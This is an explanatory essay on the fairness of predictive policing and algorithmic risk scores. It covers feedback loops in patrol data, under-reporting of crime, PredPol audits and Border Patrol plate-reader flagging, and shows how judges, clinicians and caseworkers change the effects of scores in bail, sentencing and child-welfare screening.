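Suppose two districts have the same amount of crime, but past policing has left 60 recorded incidents in district A and 40 in district B. Each day, the department sends its only patrol to the district with more records, and the officers record ten incidents there. After five days, A has 110 records and B still has 40, so A's share has risen from 60% to 73%. The officers would have found just as much crime in B, but they never patrol it because A always has more records.

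Real departments usually spread their patrols more widely. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) analysed a milder rule, under which each district's chance of a patrol equals its share of the records. They represented the records as coloured balls in an urn. In this example, the urn starts with 60 red balls for district A and 40 black balls for district B. Each day, the department draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends an officer to the matching district. If the officer finds a crime, the department adds another ball of the same colour.

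When the officer is equally likely to find crime in either district, A's long-run share of patrols follows a beta distribution whose shape depends only on the starting numbers. With 60 balls for A and 40 for the other district, A's share averages 60%, and 95% of draws fall between about 50% and 69%. With 6 and 4 balls, the average is the same, but the range is about 30% to 86%. With 60% of the patrols, A supplies about 60% of the new records, which seem to confirm the forecast. Unlike under the all-or-nothing rule, the imbalance doesn't grow on average, but the department never learns that the imbalance is a mistake.

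Unequal crime rates produce a more extreme result. Suppose a patrol finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. Ensign and colleagues prove that the department will eventually send all its patrols to B. B's share of new records is always slightly higher than its share of existing records. If the districts start with equal records, for example, B supplies 52.4% of the next ones, so later patrols tend to favour B a little more.

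The shift of patrols towards B can be very slow. If each district starts with 50 records and the numbers grow at their expected rates, B gets 90% of the patrols only after it has more than a trillion records. Larger differences in crime between the districts speed up the shift, and so does discarding old records, as PredPol does. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation with both features, using estimates of drug crime in two Oakland neighbourhoods. The neighbourhood with more crime had 57% of the total, but within 1,000 simulated days it was getting nearly all the patrols.

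The loop is much weaker if residents also report crimes, because their reports arrive from both districts wherever the patrol goes. Ensign and colleagues distinguish these *reported incidents* from *discovered incidents*, which officers find themselves. If the two kinds carry equal weight and residents report crime in proportion to its true rate, Ensign and colleagues' formula gives the district with the 11% rate 53.6% of patrols in the long run, slightly more than its 52.4% share of crime.

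Ensign and colleagues propose correcting the model's data by leaving out a larger share of the incidents police discover in districts they visit more often. Suppose that over 100 days a patrol visits district A 90 times and district B 10 times, and finds ten crimes on each visit. The raw records show 900 crimes in A and 100 in B. If the department drops 90% of A's records and 10% of B's, 90 remain for each, which correctly reflects that the districts are equal. The department can do this without changing the forecasting software.

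The correction assumes that officers are equally good at finding crime in both districts. If they search twice as many people per visit in A and so record twice as many offences, the corrected data will still show twice as much crime there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solutions might fail if recorded crime does not track true crime.

### Drug crime in Oakland

Lum and Isaac tested PredPol's published algorithm on drug crime, because police find most of it only where they look. To estimate drug use without police data, they combined a national health survey with a synthetic population, a set of simulated residents matching Oakland's demographics. By this estimate, drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests in 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, two areas with mostly non-white and low-income residents. These areas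 had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

Lum and Isaac ran the algorithm on the police records to forecast crime for each day of 2011. Patrols following the forecasts would have targeted Black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups used drugs at similar rates. To test for feedback, they added 20% to the number of crimes observed wherever the algorithm sent a patrol, and fed the extra crimes into later forecasts. Over time, the forecasts placed a growing share of expected crime in the areas the algorithm had already targeted.

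Their estimates place drug crimes near users' homes, though people also buy and use drugs elsewhere. In *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016), published by the human-rights data organisation HRDAG, they reply that about 65% of the recorded incidents involved possession rather than dealing, which makes home addresses a reasonable guide. They add, correctly, that the feedback result holds even if the estimates are inaccurate. However, it depends on the 20% increase, which they assumed rather than measured.

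PredPol objects that it does not use drug offences, traffic citations or arrests to make predictions. If so, the simulation describes a misuse of the algorithm rather than its normal operation. The simulation still matters because the same code gave a misleading picture of drug crime when supplied with a different kind of record.

### When victims supply the data

Police forecasts can instead use data on burglaries, car thefts and robberies, which police mostly hear about from the public. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites estimates that victims and witnesses supply about 80% of crime reports, and police at the scene about 6%. Using these data weakens the feedback loop but makes the forecasts depend on which victims call the police.

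*The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021) tested how much uneven crime reporting matters. It used a survey of about 10,000 people by the chamber of commerce in Bogotá, Colombia, which asked whether they had been victims of crime and, if so, had told the police. The share of victims who reported the crime ranged from 13% to 33% across the city's 19 urban districts.

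| District | Residents who were victims in half a year | Victims who reported the crime | Reporting victims as a share of residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usaquén | 18% | 13% | 2.3% |
| Kennedy | 13% | 28% | 3.6% |

In Bogotá, the district of Usaquén has more crime victims relative to its population than Kennedy, but Kennedy looks more dangerous in police records. Akpinar and colleagues used a victim survey to simulate six years of crime in the city. They trained one model on all the simulated crimes and another on only the reported ones, and counted the 50 one-kilometre squares with the highest forecasts each day as hot spots. The model trained on all crimes predicted about the right number of hot spots in each district. The model trained on reported crimes predicted 20.4% of the true number in Usaquén and 126.1% in Kennedy.

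In the simulation, only residents change the forecasts, by deciding whether to report a crime. Patrols do not affect the data, so there is no feedback loop, and no officer makes a biased arrest. Under these forecasts, victims in Usaquén would lose protection and people in Kennedy would see more police than the crime there justified.

Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate, to correct for unreported crime, brought the number of hot spots in most districts closer to the truth but often put them in the wrong places. Suppose one square has ten crimes and another has five, and victims report 20% of them. We would expect two reports from the first square and one from the second, but by chance it could easily be the other way round. Dividing by 20% then gives estimates of five crimes in the first square and ten in the second, so the patrol goes to the wrong square. Correcting each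 square separately would require surveys of hundreds of tiny areas.

We also cannot assume that people in poor or minority neighbourhoods are less likely to report crime. Akpinar and colleagues cite American research in which victims were most likely to report an assault when both victim and attacker were Black. If that pattern holds locally, a system trained on victims' reports could send extra patrols to Black neighbourhoods because their residents are more willing to call the police.

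Police can also affect reporting. The Markup later cited a study of New York City in which more police use of force in a neighbourhood led to fewer calls to 311, the city's line for complaints about things like potholes. If people also stop reporting crimes, heavy policing could eventually make a neighbourhood look safer in the data. Such a response from affected people would support the sociotechnical claim, but 311 calls are only indirect evidence that it happens.

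Researchers are still looking for ways to detect uneven reporting without a local survey. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing an area's crime reports with those of similar areas. Analysts can use unusual patterns to decide where to investigate, but the paper warns that these patterns do not measure unreported crime.

All these simulations leave out deterrence, the main reason for sending patrols. If officers in a marked square prevent burglaries, fewer victims there will call the police, and the square's forecast should fall. That would partly counteract the feedback loop. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which models Baltimore, lists the same omission among its limitations. Researchers need field experiments to find out whether patrols mainly discover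 crimes or prevent them.

### The Los Angeles field trial

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) uses data from a trial in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Every day, a human analyst and PredPol's algorithm each prepared a map with twenty boxes for officers to patrol. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from vehicles. The researchers randomly chose which map each division's officers received, and the officers did not know whether the analyst or the algorithm had made it.

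Adding up the three divisions gives these figures for Black, Latino and white people:

| | Analyst's map | Algorithm's map |
|---|---|---|
| All arrests | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black share | 41.0% | 40.6% |
| Latino share | 45.2% | 46.0% |
| White share | 13.8% | 13.4% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black share inside the boxes | 48.5% | 55.8% |

Brantingham and colleagues found no statistically significant difference in arrests by race, either across the divisions or inside the boxes marked on the patrol maps. Arrests inside the boxes roughly doubled with the algorithm's map, but so did reported crimes there. Arrests per crime were about the same in two divisions and lower in the third. The figures include an adjustment for the smaller number of days that one division used the algorithm's map.

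This is useful evidence against the fear that the algorithm would immediately lead officers to arrest a larger share of minority suspects. The comparison across divisions is a weak test, however, because only 6% of arrests on algorithm days happened inside the boxes. A 20-percentage-point rise in the Black share of those arrests would have raised the overall share by little more than one point. The comparison inside the boxes is more direct but involves few arrests, so by a rough calculation the combined figures are compatible with anything from a 2-point fall in the Black share to a 17-point rise.

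The trial also compared the algorithm with an analyst, not with ordinary patrols or a map of where crime actually occurred. The analyst and the algorithm both relied on police records, so they could have sent officers to the same over-policed areas. Brantingham and colleagues say their results cannot show whether arrests were biased to begin with. They also had no data on stops and searches that did not lead to an arrest.

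The trial also could not easily detect a feedback loop, because the department switched between maps from day to day. Incidents that officers recorded on an algorithm day were available to the analyst the next day, so any distortion would have built up under both conditions. A better test would assign whole police divisions to one method for a year or more and compare how their records changed.

*Randomized controlled field trials of predictive policing* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2015), the original report on the experiment, also examined whether the patrols reduced crime. At average levels of patrolling, crime fell by 7.4% with the algorithm's map and 3.5% with the analyst's, but the estimates were too uncertain to show that the algorithm did better. *What Works in American Policing, Part 6*, a 2026 review from the R Street Institute, notes that several of the researchers had a financial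 stake in PredPol. It also reports that a randomised trial of a different model in Shreveport, Louisiana, found no meaningful drop in property crime.

Results from Pittsburgh were more encouraging. Akpinar and colleagues report that serious violent crime fell by 34% in temporary hot spots and 24% in chronic ones, with only four arrests during 20,000 patrols. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020), the paper on that experiment, advises against training models on arrests. It also recommends including temporary hot spots and choosing at random among chronic ones with similar forecasts, so that patrols don't always go to the same communities.

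The Los Angeles and Pittsburgh programmes differed in too many ways to compare precisely, but the figure of four arrests in 20,000 patrols illustrates that a forecast does not determine what officers do when they arrive. A resident of a marked square might see a police car pass or might be stopped and searched, and no measure of the model's accuracy captures that difference.

### Where the predictions fell

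Police departments rarely publish their forecasts. The Markup and the technology site Gizmodo obtained millions of PredPol forecasts from an unsecured server and analysed 5.9 million of them, covering 38 American cities and counties between 2018 and 2021. They compared the forecast locations with census data for block groups, which are areas that usually contain 600 to 3,000 people.

In 32 of the 38 places, the most-targeted block groups had a higher proportion of Black or Latino residents than the place as a whole. In 27, they had a higher proportion of low-income households. One block group in Jacksonville, Texas, with 1,810 residents, received 12,187 predictions in less than two years, or 19 a day. The company said the department had misused the software by setting too many daily shifts, which produced extra predictions.

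The overall relationship with race was fairly weak. Within a typical city or county, the number of predictions for a block group had a correlation of 0.16 with its Black population and −0.26 with its white population. The Markup cautions that block groups are much larger than PredPol's squares, so these correlations could miss differences between neighbouring streets.

An uneven map can be fair. If burglary is more common in poor neighbourhoods, sending equal patrols everywhere would leave poor victims with less protection relative to their risk. The audit could not settle this because, like the software, it had no record of unreported crime. It does show who would be harmed if the forecasts were wrong or the patrols heavy-handed.

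In 2018, a team led by one of PredPol's founders estimated that in Indianapolis the company's software would have exposed Latino residents to two to four times as much patrolling as white residents. The team found a way to reduce the gap, though it made the predictions less accurate. PredPol did not adopt it, and its chief executive said the change would reduce protection for the neighbourhoods with the most victims. This response treated patrols as a benefit. In healthcare, almost everyone agrees that selection for extra care is good for the patient, but people disagree about whether a patrol is a service or a burden. The same gap can therefore look like fair protection to one person and discrimination to another.

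The Markup also compared the predictions with arrests in 11 places and found that arrest rates in the predicted areas were the same whether or not the software had predicted a crime that day. One possible reason is that officers ignored the predictions.

### How often the predictions came true

To measure the software's accuracy, auditors need to know where officers went, because a patrol might prevent a predicted crime. Only Plainfield, New Jersey, gave The Markup enough of this information. Its officers had visited 129 of 23,760 predicted locations, and officials said those visits were coincidences because the department had never used the software to direct patrols. Patrols could therefore have prevented few of the predicted crimes, which made Plainfield a good place to test the forecasts.

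The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023) checked the 23,631 predictions from February to December 2018 that had no patrol visit. It counted a prediction as correct if someone reported a crime of the predicted type during the shift in the predicted area, which it enlarged slightly to be generous. Fewer than 100 predictions, or less than 0.5%, were correct. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary.

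These figures are partly a result of how many predictions the software made. It made 80 a day in a city that averaged about one relevant crime a day. Even if each of the 336 reported crimes had matched a separate prediction, only 1.4% of the predictions would have been correct. The true positive rate is more informative, but it was also poor. The software correctly predicted 34 of the 336 crimes, or 10%, which The Markup judged slightly better than picking locations at random.

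Unreported crimes could explain some of the apparent false alarms, but probably not many. Even if victims had reported only 40% of crimes, and the software had predicted the rest equally well, little more than 1% of its predictions would have been correct.

The setting probably matters too. Los Angeles has far more crime than Plainfield, and the company warned another small city, Elgin in Illinois, that the software might not work well where crime was low. Plainfield's records also did not show whether a resident or a patrolling officer had reported each crime, so the city could not have applied the correction that Ensign and colleagues propose.

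The Markup's follow-up article, *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023), reports that none of the other 37 departments could name an arrest that resulted directly from a prediction. This makes it hard to attribute particular arrests to the software, though it could still have changed where officers drove without anyone noting the reason.

### From hot spots to suspicious drivers

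Geolitica closed at the end of 2023, and its customers moved to a patrol-management platform run by SoundThinking, formerly ShotSpotter. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's prediction code, although it had bought HunchLab, another predictive policing product, in 2018. Some American cities have banned predictive policing, but by late 2026 police and border agencies were using newer systems to look for suspicious patterns in people's movements.

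The largest known example is the US Border Patrol's monitoring of millions of drivers across the country, which Tau and Burke (2025) revealed in *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with ‘suspicious’ travel patterns*. Cameras record licence plates, and an algorithm flags vehicles whose starting point, destination and route look suspicious. Federal agents may then alert local police, who stop the driver for something like speeding or failing to signal (FIPA, *Takeaways from AP report on how Border Patrol monitors US drivers*).

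The system has since drawn on other kinds of data. In September, Cox's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* (2026) reported that Border Patrol units were analysing financial data and having local police pull over people who were not suspected of any particular crime. EPIC's *CBP’s Predictive Policing Units Have Financial Data* identifies the units as Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams. The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer. Then, he uncovered a surveillance network* (2026) reports that residents of Southern California have noticed new licence plate readers that appear to belong to the Border Patrol.

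Local police can buy similar tools. Greenwood (2026), in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, describes an October report by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) on Flock Safety, a company with around 120,000 plate-reading cameras. Flock has advertised a feature that alerts police when suspect vehicles appear in several states. The report includes the case of Grace Knowles, whom an officer stopped during a road trip in 2025. Knowles said the officer first complained that she had spent too long in the left lane, then told her a scan of her licence plate had shown suspicious travel patterns. Laperruque (2026), in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions*, adds that the officer claimed to be with the FBI.

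These tools direct attention to a particular vehicle, so they are closer to Chicago's heat list than to PredPol's maps of hot spots. Plate readers also have well-established uses, such as finding stolen cars, in which police look for a vehicle connected to a known crime. The newer systems flag vehicles for possible involvement in crime without a known crime to start from.

There appears to be no published audit of how often the Border Patrol's flags are right. The ACLU says less than 1% of the vehicles that plate readers scan have any link to wrongdoing. That is a base rate, not a measure of accuracy, but it shows how difficult the task is. Suppose 1% of 10,000 drivers are smuggling something, and an algorithm flags 90% of the smugglers and 5% of everyone else. It flags 90 smugglers and 495 innocent people, so about 85% of its flags are wrong. If one driver in 1,000 is a smuggler, about 98%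 of its flags are wrong.

These systems could also develop a feedback loop. If agents use the results of stops to improve the algorithm, they will learn about smuggling only among the drivers it already flags. A driver whose unusual route never triggers a flag will rarely appear in the data, just as district B never received a patrol.

When police use minor traffic violations as the reason for stops, errors are hard to count. *The Highway Tip Sheet* (Uncovered Investigates, 2026) describes one of the cases behind Cox's report, in which a Montana trooper stopped Kyle Olson for an obstructed licence plate and did not mention at the roadside that a federal intelligence referral had come first. If police file such a stop as an ordinary traffic matter, an innocent driver cannot know that an algorithm was involved, and an auditor searching police records will not find the false positive.

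## How judges, clinicians and caseworkers change what a score does

An algorithm can flag a licence plate, but an officer decides whether to stop the car. Judges, doctors and caseworkers can also ignore a score, so a developer who tests only the score has not tested the decisions people receive. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argue that this approach basically mistakes what fairness is, because they see fairness as a property of social and legal systems, such as criminal justice, and not of the technical tools inside them.

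### Five traps

One of the five traps that Selbst and colleagues describe is the *framing trap*, which is leaving out part of the system that a claim of fairness is supposed to cover. Their main example is bail. After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or keep them in jail until trial. A risk tool predicts whether the defendant will miss court or commit another crime. Its developer might guarantee that, at certain thresholds, the racial gap in treatment stays below some figure, but that guarantee depends on judges doing what the tool recommends.

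Suppose a tool recommends release for 700 of 1,000 white defendants and 700 of 1,000 Black defendants, and judges jail everyone it doesn't recommend releasing. If judges follow the release recommendations for 90% of the white defendants and 70% of the Black defendants, they release 630 white defendants and 490 Black defendants. The tool's recommendations satisfy statistical parity, but the court's release rates differ by 14 percentage points.

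A gap in release rates can appear even if judges follow the tool equally often for both groups. Suppose a judge used to release 60% of white defendants and 40% of Black defendants, and the tool recommends releasing 70% of each group. If the judge now follows the tool in a random half of cases and decides the rest as before, the release rates are 65% for white defendants and 55% for Black defendants.

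The *portability trap* is moving a tool to a place where its assumptions don't hold. Programmers learn to value code that works anywhere, but Selbst and colleagues warn that even two courts may differ too much to share a tool. They compare such tools to the French generators and light bulbs that failed in West Africa, which the anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied. The engineers had not considered how villages might share a generator, or how people metered and paid for electricity.

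The *formalism trap* is treating a mathematical measure as the whole meaning of fairness. Under the law, fairness also depends on reasons and procedures. It is illegal to fire someone because of race but legal to fire the same person for poor work, although the outcome is identical. Even the 80% rule is only the first step in deciding whether a hiring test is legal. An employer whose test fails it can show that the test is relevant to the job, and the applicant can reply that an equally effective test would discriminate less.

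The *ripple effect trap* is overlooking how people respond to a new tool. A judge might defer to a score because it looks rigorous, or resist it as a private company's intrusion. That response might change after a year of seeing scores. The tool can also shift people's aims. Punishment has several aims, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution, but a risk score addresses only one, keeping dangerous people off the streets. Judges who rely on the score may give that aim more weight.

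The *solutionism trap* is the assumption that the answer must involve technology. A team that starts with a model and gradually adds context never asks whether to build one. For example, if defendants miss court mainly because they are poor, paying their bus fares might do more good than predicting who will miss court.

These traps are things that could go wrong, but evidence from real courts is harder to find. *Judging Risk*, a law review article, argues that the debate over bias in risk tools has neglected how judges use them in practice. Economists have studied this in Kentucky and Virginia.

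### Bail in Kentucky

Money bail can keep people in jail before they have been convicted of anything. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes Keith White, whom Kentucky police arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. White could not pay his $7,500 bail and spent 83 days in jail before trial.

Kentucky has scored defendants' risk since 1976. The version it used from March 2011 assigned points for twelve yes-or-no questions. For instance, a new charge while another case was pending added seven points, and a history of drug or alcohol abuse added two. Scores up to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 or more high. Judges learned the risk level but not the exact score. In spring 2011, 90% of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32% of them.

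In June 2011, a new state law recommended no money bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants. The scoring method stayed the same, so Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, could study the effect of adding a recommendation to an existing prediction. Albright compared the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants with the change for high-risk defendants, for whom the law recommended nothing, in about 142,000 cases.

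The recommendation raised the share of white defendants who avoided money bail by 17.5 percentage points and the share of Black defendants who did so by 9.4 points. Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores had avoided money bail at similar rates before the law, but afterwards the white defendants were about 10 points more likely to avoid it.

Black defendants had higher scores on average, which explains part of the overall gap. Albright calculates that if judges had followed the recommendations in every case, Black defendants would have been 3.3 percentage points less likely than white defendants to avoid money bail, compared with the actual difference of 9.3 points.

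Most of the racial difference in response came from differences between judges. Kentucky's judges work in particular counties, and in over half of those counties fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. A judge's response to the recommendation was 4.1 points smaller for every additional 10 percentage points in the share of the judge's defendants who were Black. Once Albright accounted for each judge's own response, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant.

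A statewide gap can therefore grow even if every judge treats Black and white defendants alike. Suppose one judge sees 900 white and 100 Black defendants and becomes 20 points more lenient to both groups. Another sees 500 of each and becomes 5 points more lenient to both. On average, leniency rises by 14.6 points for white defendants and 7.5 points for Black defendants.

In Albright's explanation, judges responded to the recommendation because it protected them from blame. If a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, everyone can see the mistake, but nobody can see that a jailed defendant would have behaved well. After the law took effect, a judge could point to the legislature's advice. Judges in racially mixed counties may have felt that this gave them less protection, though the data are not enough to confirm this.

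The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which some had not been doing. In a later draft, Albright (2025) estimates that judges had already consulted it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30–40% for defendants near the cutoff, compared with 50% in the earlier draft. The figures by race are not adjusted in this way, so part of the racial difference may come from judges who had previously ignored the risk levels.

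The same recommendation, based on the same score, had different effects in different courts. An engineer who examined only the twelve questions could not have predicted this difference. These results are evidence against the view that fairness requires only that engineers correct the model.

### Biased advice to clinicians

The difference between a prediction and a recommendation matters in medicine too. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) reports an online experiment with 438 clinicians and 516 people without clinical expertise. Participants read about people in mental health emergencies and chose whether to send medical help or the police.

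Without advice, the participants' decisions showed no bias. When a deliberately biased AI system recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often for Black and Muslim men. When the system only flagged a risk of violence and left the choice of action to participants, their decisions remained unbiased.

The clinicians were responding to written cases, with no patient at risk and no colleague to consult, so the effect could be larger or smaller in a real emergency service. But the experiment shows that clinical training did not protect them from biased instructions. It also suggests that hospitals could take an inexpensive precaution by testing different ways of presenting a score before they introduce it.

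### Sentencing in Virginia

In the early 2000s, Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies such as fraud, larceny and drug offences. The state wanted judges to divert low-risk offenders from jail or prison to alternatives such as probation. The score did not use race, but it weighted age heavily. Being under 30 added 13 points, while five or more previous adult incarcerations added nine.

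*Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) found that judges paid some attention to the score. Defendants who scored just low enough for a diversion recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above the cutoff, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. But judges followed only 44% of diversion recommendations, and they diverted 16% of defendants without one. One judge dismissed the score, telling researchers, "I also don't go to psychics," but half of Virginia's judges said in a survey that they always or almost always considered it.

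Stevenson and Doleac measured the overall effect by comparing eligible and ineligible defendants before and after the change. The tool did not reduce incarceration, because judges became harsher towards defendants without a recommendation as they became more lenient towards those with one. They also found no robust evidence that the tool reduced reoffending.

A companion tool for sex offenders had the opposite effect from the one the state intended. It allowed longer sentences for people with high scores and never recommended shorter ones. But after its introduction, the share of people convicted of rape who were incarcerated fell by 5 percentage points, and their sentences fell by about 24%. Nobody could have predicted this from the tool's formula. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score gave judges a second opinion to cite if a lenient sentence caused a public outcry, much like the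 protection from blame in Kentucky. Several judges had offered this theory in interviews.

For nonviolent offenders, judges' discretion reduced the harm to young people. The tool raised the probability of incarceration for defendants under 23 by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In a simulation where judges followed the tool completely, the increase was 15 points. The tool counted youth as a sign of danger, while judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy because young people are more impulsive and many grow out of crime.

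Stevenson and Doleac found no change in racial disparities statewide, though they could not rule out a relative increase of about 12% in Black defendants' sentences. Among the half of judges who responded most to the tool, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants'. This was partly because Black defendants had higher scores and partly because judges were more lenient to white defendants than to Black defendants with the same high scores.

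The *Online Appendix* (2023) to the published paper compares defendants who had the same judge, risk score and guideline sentence. It estimates that Black defendants received sentences about 12% longer than other defendants did, and that people under 23 received sentences about 23% shorter than older people did. Unlike in Kentucky, a racial gap remained among defendants with the same judge. Judges may have had relevant information that is missing from the data, so discrimination may not explain the whole 12% gap.

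A later study of over 50,000 convictions in Virginia had a similar result on race. According to Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* (2024), AI recommendations made low-risk offenders significantly more likely to avoid incarceration, but judges who used them still appeared to discriminate against Black offenders.

The score was a weak predictor of reoffending, so ignoring it was not obviously a mistake. If one person who reoffended and one who did not were picked at random, the one who reoffended had the higher score about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stevenson and Doleac's own model, which used much more information, reached only 59%.

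### Child-welfare screening in Pennsylvania

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child abuse and neglect to investigate. A tool gives each report a risk score, which the workers can override. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) analysed four years of these decisions and interviewed the workers.

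If the county had used the score alone, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The workers said they looked at the whole situation, including the details of the allegation, and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses.

A smaller gap is not necessarily fairer, because an investigation can protect a child but can also frighten a family that has done nothing wrong. If the extra reports about Black children that the workers screened out mostly described poverty, the workers spared families needless investigations. If some described real danger, the smaller gap left children at risk. Researchers cannot tell which happened by measuring the gap alone.

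### Why discretion works in both directions

These studies appear to conflict partly because they make different comparisons. One is between people with a score and people before they had it, and another is between people with a score and the score alone.

| Gap | People with the score, compared with before | People with the score, compared with the score alone |
|---|---|---|
| Black and white defendants, Kentucky bail | Wider | Wider |
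| Black and white defendants, Virginia sentencing | No detectable change statewide; wider among the most responsive judges | Unclear; depends on the simulation |
| Young and older defendants, Virginia sentencing | Wider | Narrower |
| Black and white children, Allegheny County screening | Not measured by Cheng and colleagues | Narrower |

The row on age shows why the distinction matters. Virginia's tool led to harsher sentences for young people, but judges prevented most of the increase that would have occurred had they always followed the tool. Supporters of human discretion and critics of risk scores could both correctly cite this result.

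What the decision-makers care about explains the rest. Discretion tends to narrow a gap when they have a reason to favour the group the score disadvantages, as Virginia's judges did with young people. Allegheny County's workers also had details the score lacked and believed they knew where it went wrong. Discretion widens a gap when officials give one group less benefit of the doubt, or when the officials most willing to follow lenient advice mostly see people from another group. None of this is visible in the model, but a court or agency could look for it in its own records.

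### A person as a safeguard

Organisations often respond to concerns about an algorithm by promising that a person will make the final decision. After Obermeyer and colleagues found racial bias in the care-management algorithm, its maker replied that clinicians were meant to use the recommendation as only one of many pieces of information. Albright cites the Kentucky results as a reason to doubt this defence, since recommendations changed judges' decisions even though judges had plenty of other information. The original audit supports this doubt, because the hospital's doctors corrected only a small part of the bias.

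In *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, Dolata and colleagues criticise the assumption behind what engineers call keeping a *human in the loop*, which is that the person is independent of the algorithm and will check its work conscientiously. In practice, the algorithm directs the person's attention to certain facts and may require an answer in a certain form. The person may also decide carelessly because they believe their opinion is only one of several that count. The paper cites evidence that employees tend to explain and justify an algorithm's decisions instead of checking them for bias. It concludes that organisations should evaluate the person and the algorithm together.

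Review can also reduce errors for both groups while widening the relative gap between them. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 200 Black people and 50 white people in groups of the same size. A reviewer catches 20% of the mistakes about Black people and 40% of those about white people, which leaves 160 and 30. The difference falls from 150 people to 130, but Black people were four times as likely as white people to be wrongly flagged before the review and are more than five times as likely after it.

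The evidence supports a moderate version of the objection. Reviewers in Allegheny County acted as a check, and so did Virginia's judges when they sentenced young people, so human review can help. But an organisation cannot assume that it does. It needs to record the score's recommendation and the person's decision, and compare the overrides across groups.

### Where to draw the boundary

If the system includes the judge, it might also include the prosecutor, the legislature, local voters and the bus service to the courthouse. A system that includes everything is impossible to test. Selbst and colleagues accept that engineers can't design for every social circumstance, and that including the whole network would remove the benefits of simplifying. They reply that engineers can start with at least one technical and one social element, and state clearly which parts their claim of fairness covers.

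This makes the problem manageable, as the court studies show. Stevenson and Doleac added one social element, judges' compliance, and could then compare real sentences with simulated ones. But choosing the right element is difficult. In Kentucky, most of the racial difference came from variation between judges, which someone had to think of looking for by comparing counties. A developer who modelled an average judge would have missed most of the difference.

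Another objection is that widening the frame moves attention from the easiest part to inspect, the model, to the hardest, human judgement. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect, provided the law requires organisations to keep the necessary records. An auditor can examine a model's training data and objective, or change one fact about a person and run the model again. Judges are harder to audit because their decisions can't be rerun in this way and they may not know their own reasons.

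This is a good argument for auditing models, but a clean audit of Kentucky's score would have missed the gap that judges created. Recorded scores also make judges easier to audit. Albright could compare Black and white defendants with identical scores because the state had recorded them. That comparison is imperfect, since people with the same score may differ in ways that a judge can see and the score leaves out. If the score overstates risk for one group, treating people with equal scores equally would also be unfair to that group.

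de Troya, Kernahan and colleagues (2025), in *Misabstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, question whether the choice of boundary can be neutral. They point out that institutions simplify as much as software does. A data scientist and a caseworker in an employment service each need only part of the picture to do their jobs, and the service could not function if everyone needed all of it. The trouble comes from *misabstraction*, which means wrongly leaving out something important. Because people in different positions see different things as important, de Troya and colleagues call the decision about what to leave out political.

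The possible omissions from a fairness test fall into four frames: algorithmic, operational, organisational and institutional. Suppose software for jobseekers shows some people fewer suitable vacancies because it learned from biased hiring. An engineer can look for the fault in the model, but a jobseeker may also need a caseworker who can explain the results, an office that handles complaints and a law that makes those complaints enforceable. A test that covers only the model would miss a failure in any of these. The frames are a useful checklist, but calling the choice of what to omit political does not help an auditor with a limited budget decide which omission matters most.

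Researchers can instead judge the whole policy by comparing what happens to people with and without it, rather than modelling each part of the system. This comparison includes the effects of judges' habits, voters' pressure and anything else that affects the result, even if nobody has identified it. The results can differ greatly from predictions. Stevenson and Doleac note that a 2018 simulation of pretrial detention suggested an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. The simulation assumed that the algorithm would replace judges' discretion. In Virginia, where judges kept their discretion, there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

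Such evaluations need a comparison group and years of records, so the policy has affected thousands of people before the results are in. Those results may not hold for other judges. Researchers also have to decide which consequences count and how much. In the published version of the Virginia study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration but lengthened sentences for young people. A legislature that mainly wants fewer people in prison might accept that trade-off, while one that considers young people less blameworthy than older ones might refuse it.

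## How public dispute changes definitions, systems and rules

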